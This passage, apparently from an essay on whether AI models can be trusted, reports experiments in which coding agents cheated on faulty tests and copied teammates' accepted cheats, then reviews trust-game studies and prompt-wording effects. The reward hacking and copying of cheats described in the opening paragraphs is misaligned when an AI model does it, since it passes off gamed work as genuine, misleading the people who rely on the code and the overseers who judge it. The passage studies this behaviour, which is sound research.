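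When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. An AI reviewer that read the code rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who saw them still cheated. In another experiment, a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent.

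Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably apply. Accepting a cheat makes cheating look permitted, and some agents gave the acceptance as their reason for copying it. The cheat also gives other agents working code for a test that no honest solution can pass. If the cheat is rejected, cheating no longer looks permitted, but the agents can still see how it was done. News of Abun ben Zedaka's embezzlement led Maghribi traders to shun him, whereas news of cheating in these teams mostly taught other agents how to cheat.

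Warnings worked better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. When one honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 12 did, and after two warnings only 2 did. But when the system had already accepted the cheat before a single warning came, 82 per cent still cheated.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so not all models are susceptible. The difference between companies' models may not be stable, because Vaid cites another team's finding that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The more general lesson for somebody deciding what to delegate is that an agent's good record when working alone is poor evidence of how it will behave in a team.

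### Stakes, imitation and wording

A person can spend the money they keep in a trust game, but a model that keeps points only has a larger number in its prompt. It may still act as if the number mattered, because its instructions tell it to or because it is playing a merchant. Hardin's theory requires the trustee to have interests of its own that the relationship serves. An experiment in which reputation improves a model's behaviour shows that the model responds to a description of incentives, but not that it has anything to lose. That response could still be useful to a marketplace.

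Models have also read a great deal about these games. Economists have run thousands of experiments with the trust game since 1995, so a model that sends half its points and returns a third may be reproducing their results. GPT-4, Claude and Bard all opened by giving away about half, as people do, but their offers varied only half as much as people's. Training text can also change how a model plays. In *Social Priors* (2026), researchers trained the open model OLMo on descriptions of AI users as either helpful or harmful towards others. The version trained on descriptions of helpful users sent a stranger $3.40 out of $10 on average, while the version trained on descriptions of harmful users sent $1.10. In a second model, however, both kinds of training raised the amount sent.

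Imitation matters more to some theories than to others. On Hawley's theory, a model could be trustworthy even if it kept its commitments only because people in its training data did, provided that it had commitments to keep. On Jones's theory, it would have to treat the other person's dependence as its reason for acting. Asking the model is unlikely to show whether it does. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) gave three models a standard questionnaire about how much they trusted a partner, and compared the answers with how much they invested with the partner and how easily it persuaded them. The answers had either little correlation with the behaviour or a strong negative one.

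Small changes in wording can also reverse a result. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, had models send money to a program that always returned a fixed share. When told to maximise profit, OpenAI's o3-mini made only 40 per cent of the possible profit from a program that returned everything, because it sent too little. When told to seek risk, it made the full profit from that program, but nothing from one that never returned any money. In the single games run by Ou and colleagues, Claude returned 23 per cent by default and nothing when asked to play a selfish person.

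Vaid found a similar effect without mentioning personality or goals. When agents working alone read one extra sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. The sentence was true and did not change the rule against cheating. Someone who wants to know whether her own agent will pay the bills honestly would have to test it with the instructions, tools and colleagues it will have, and test it again whenever any of them changes.
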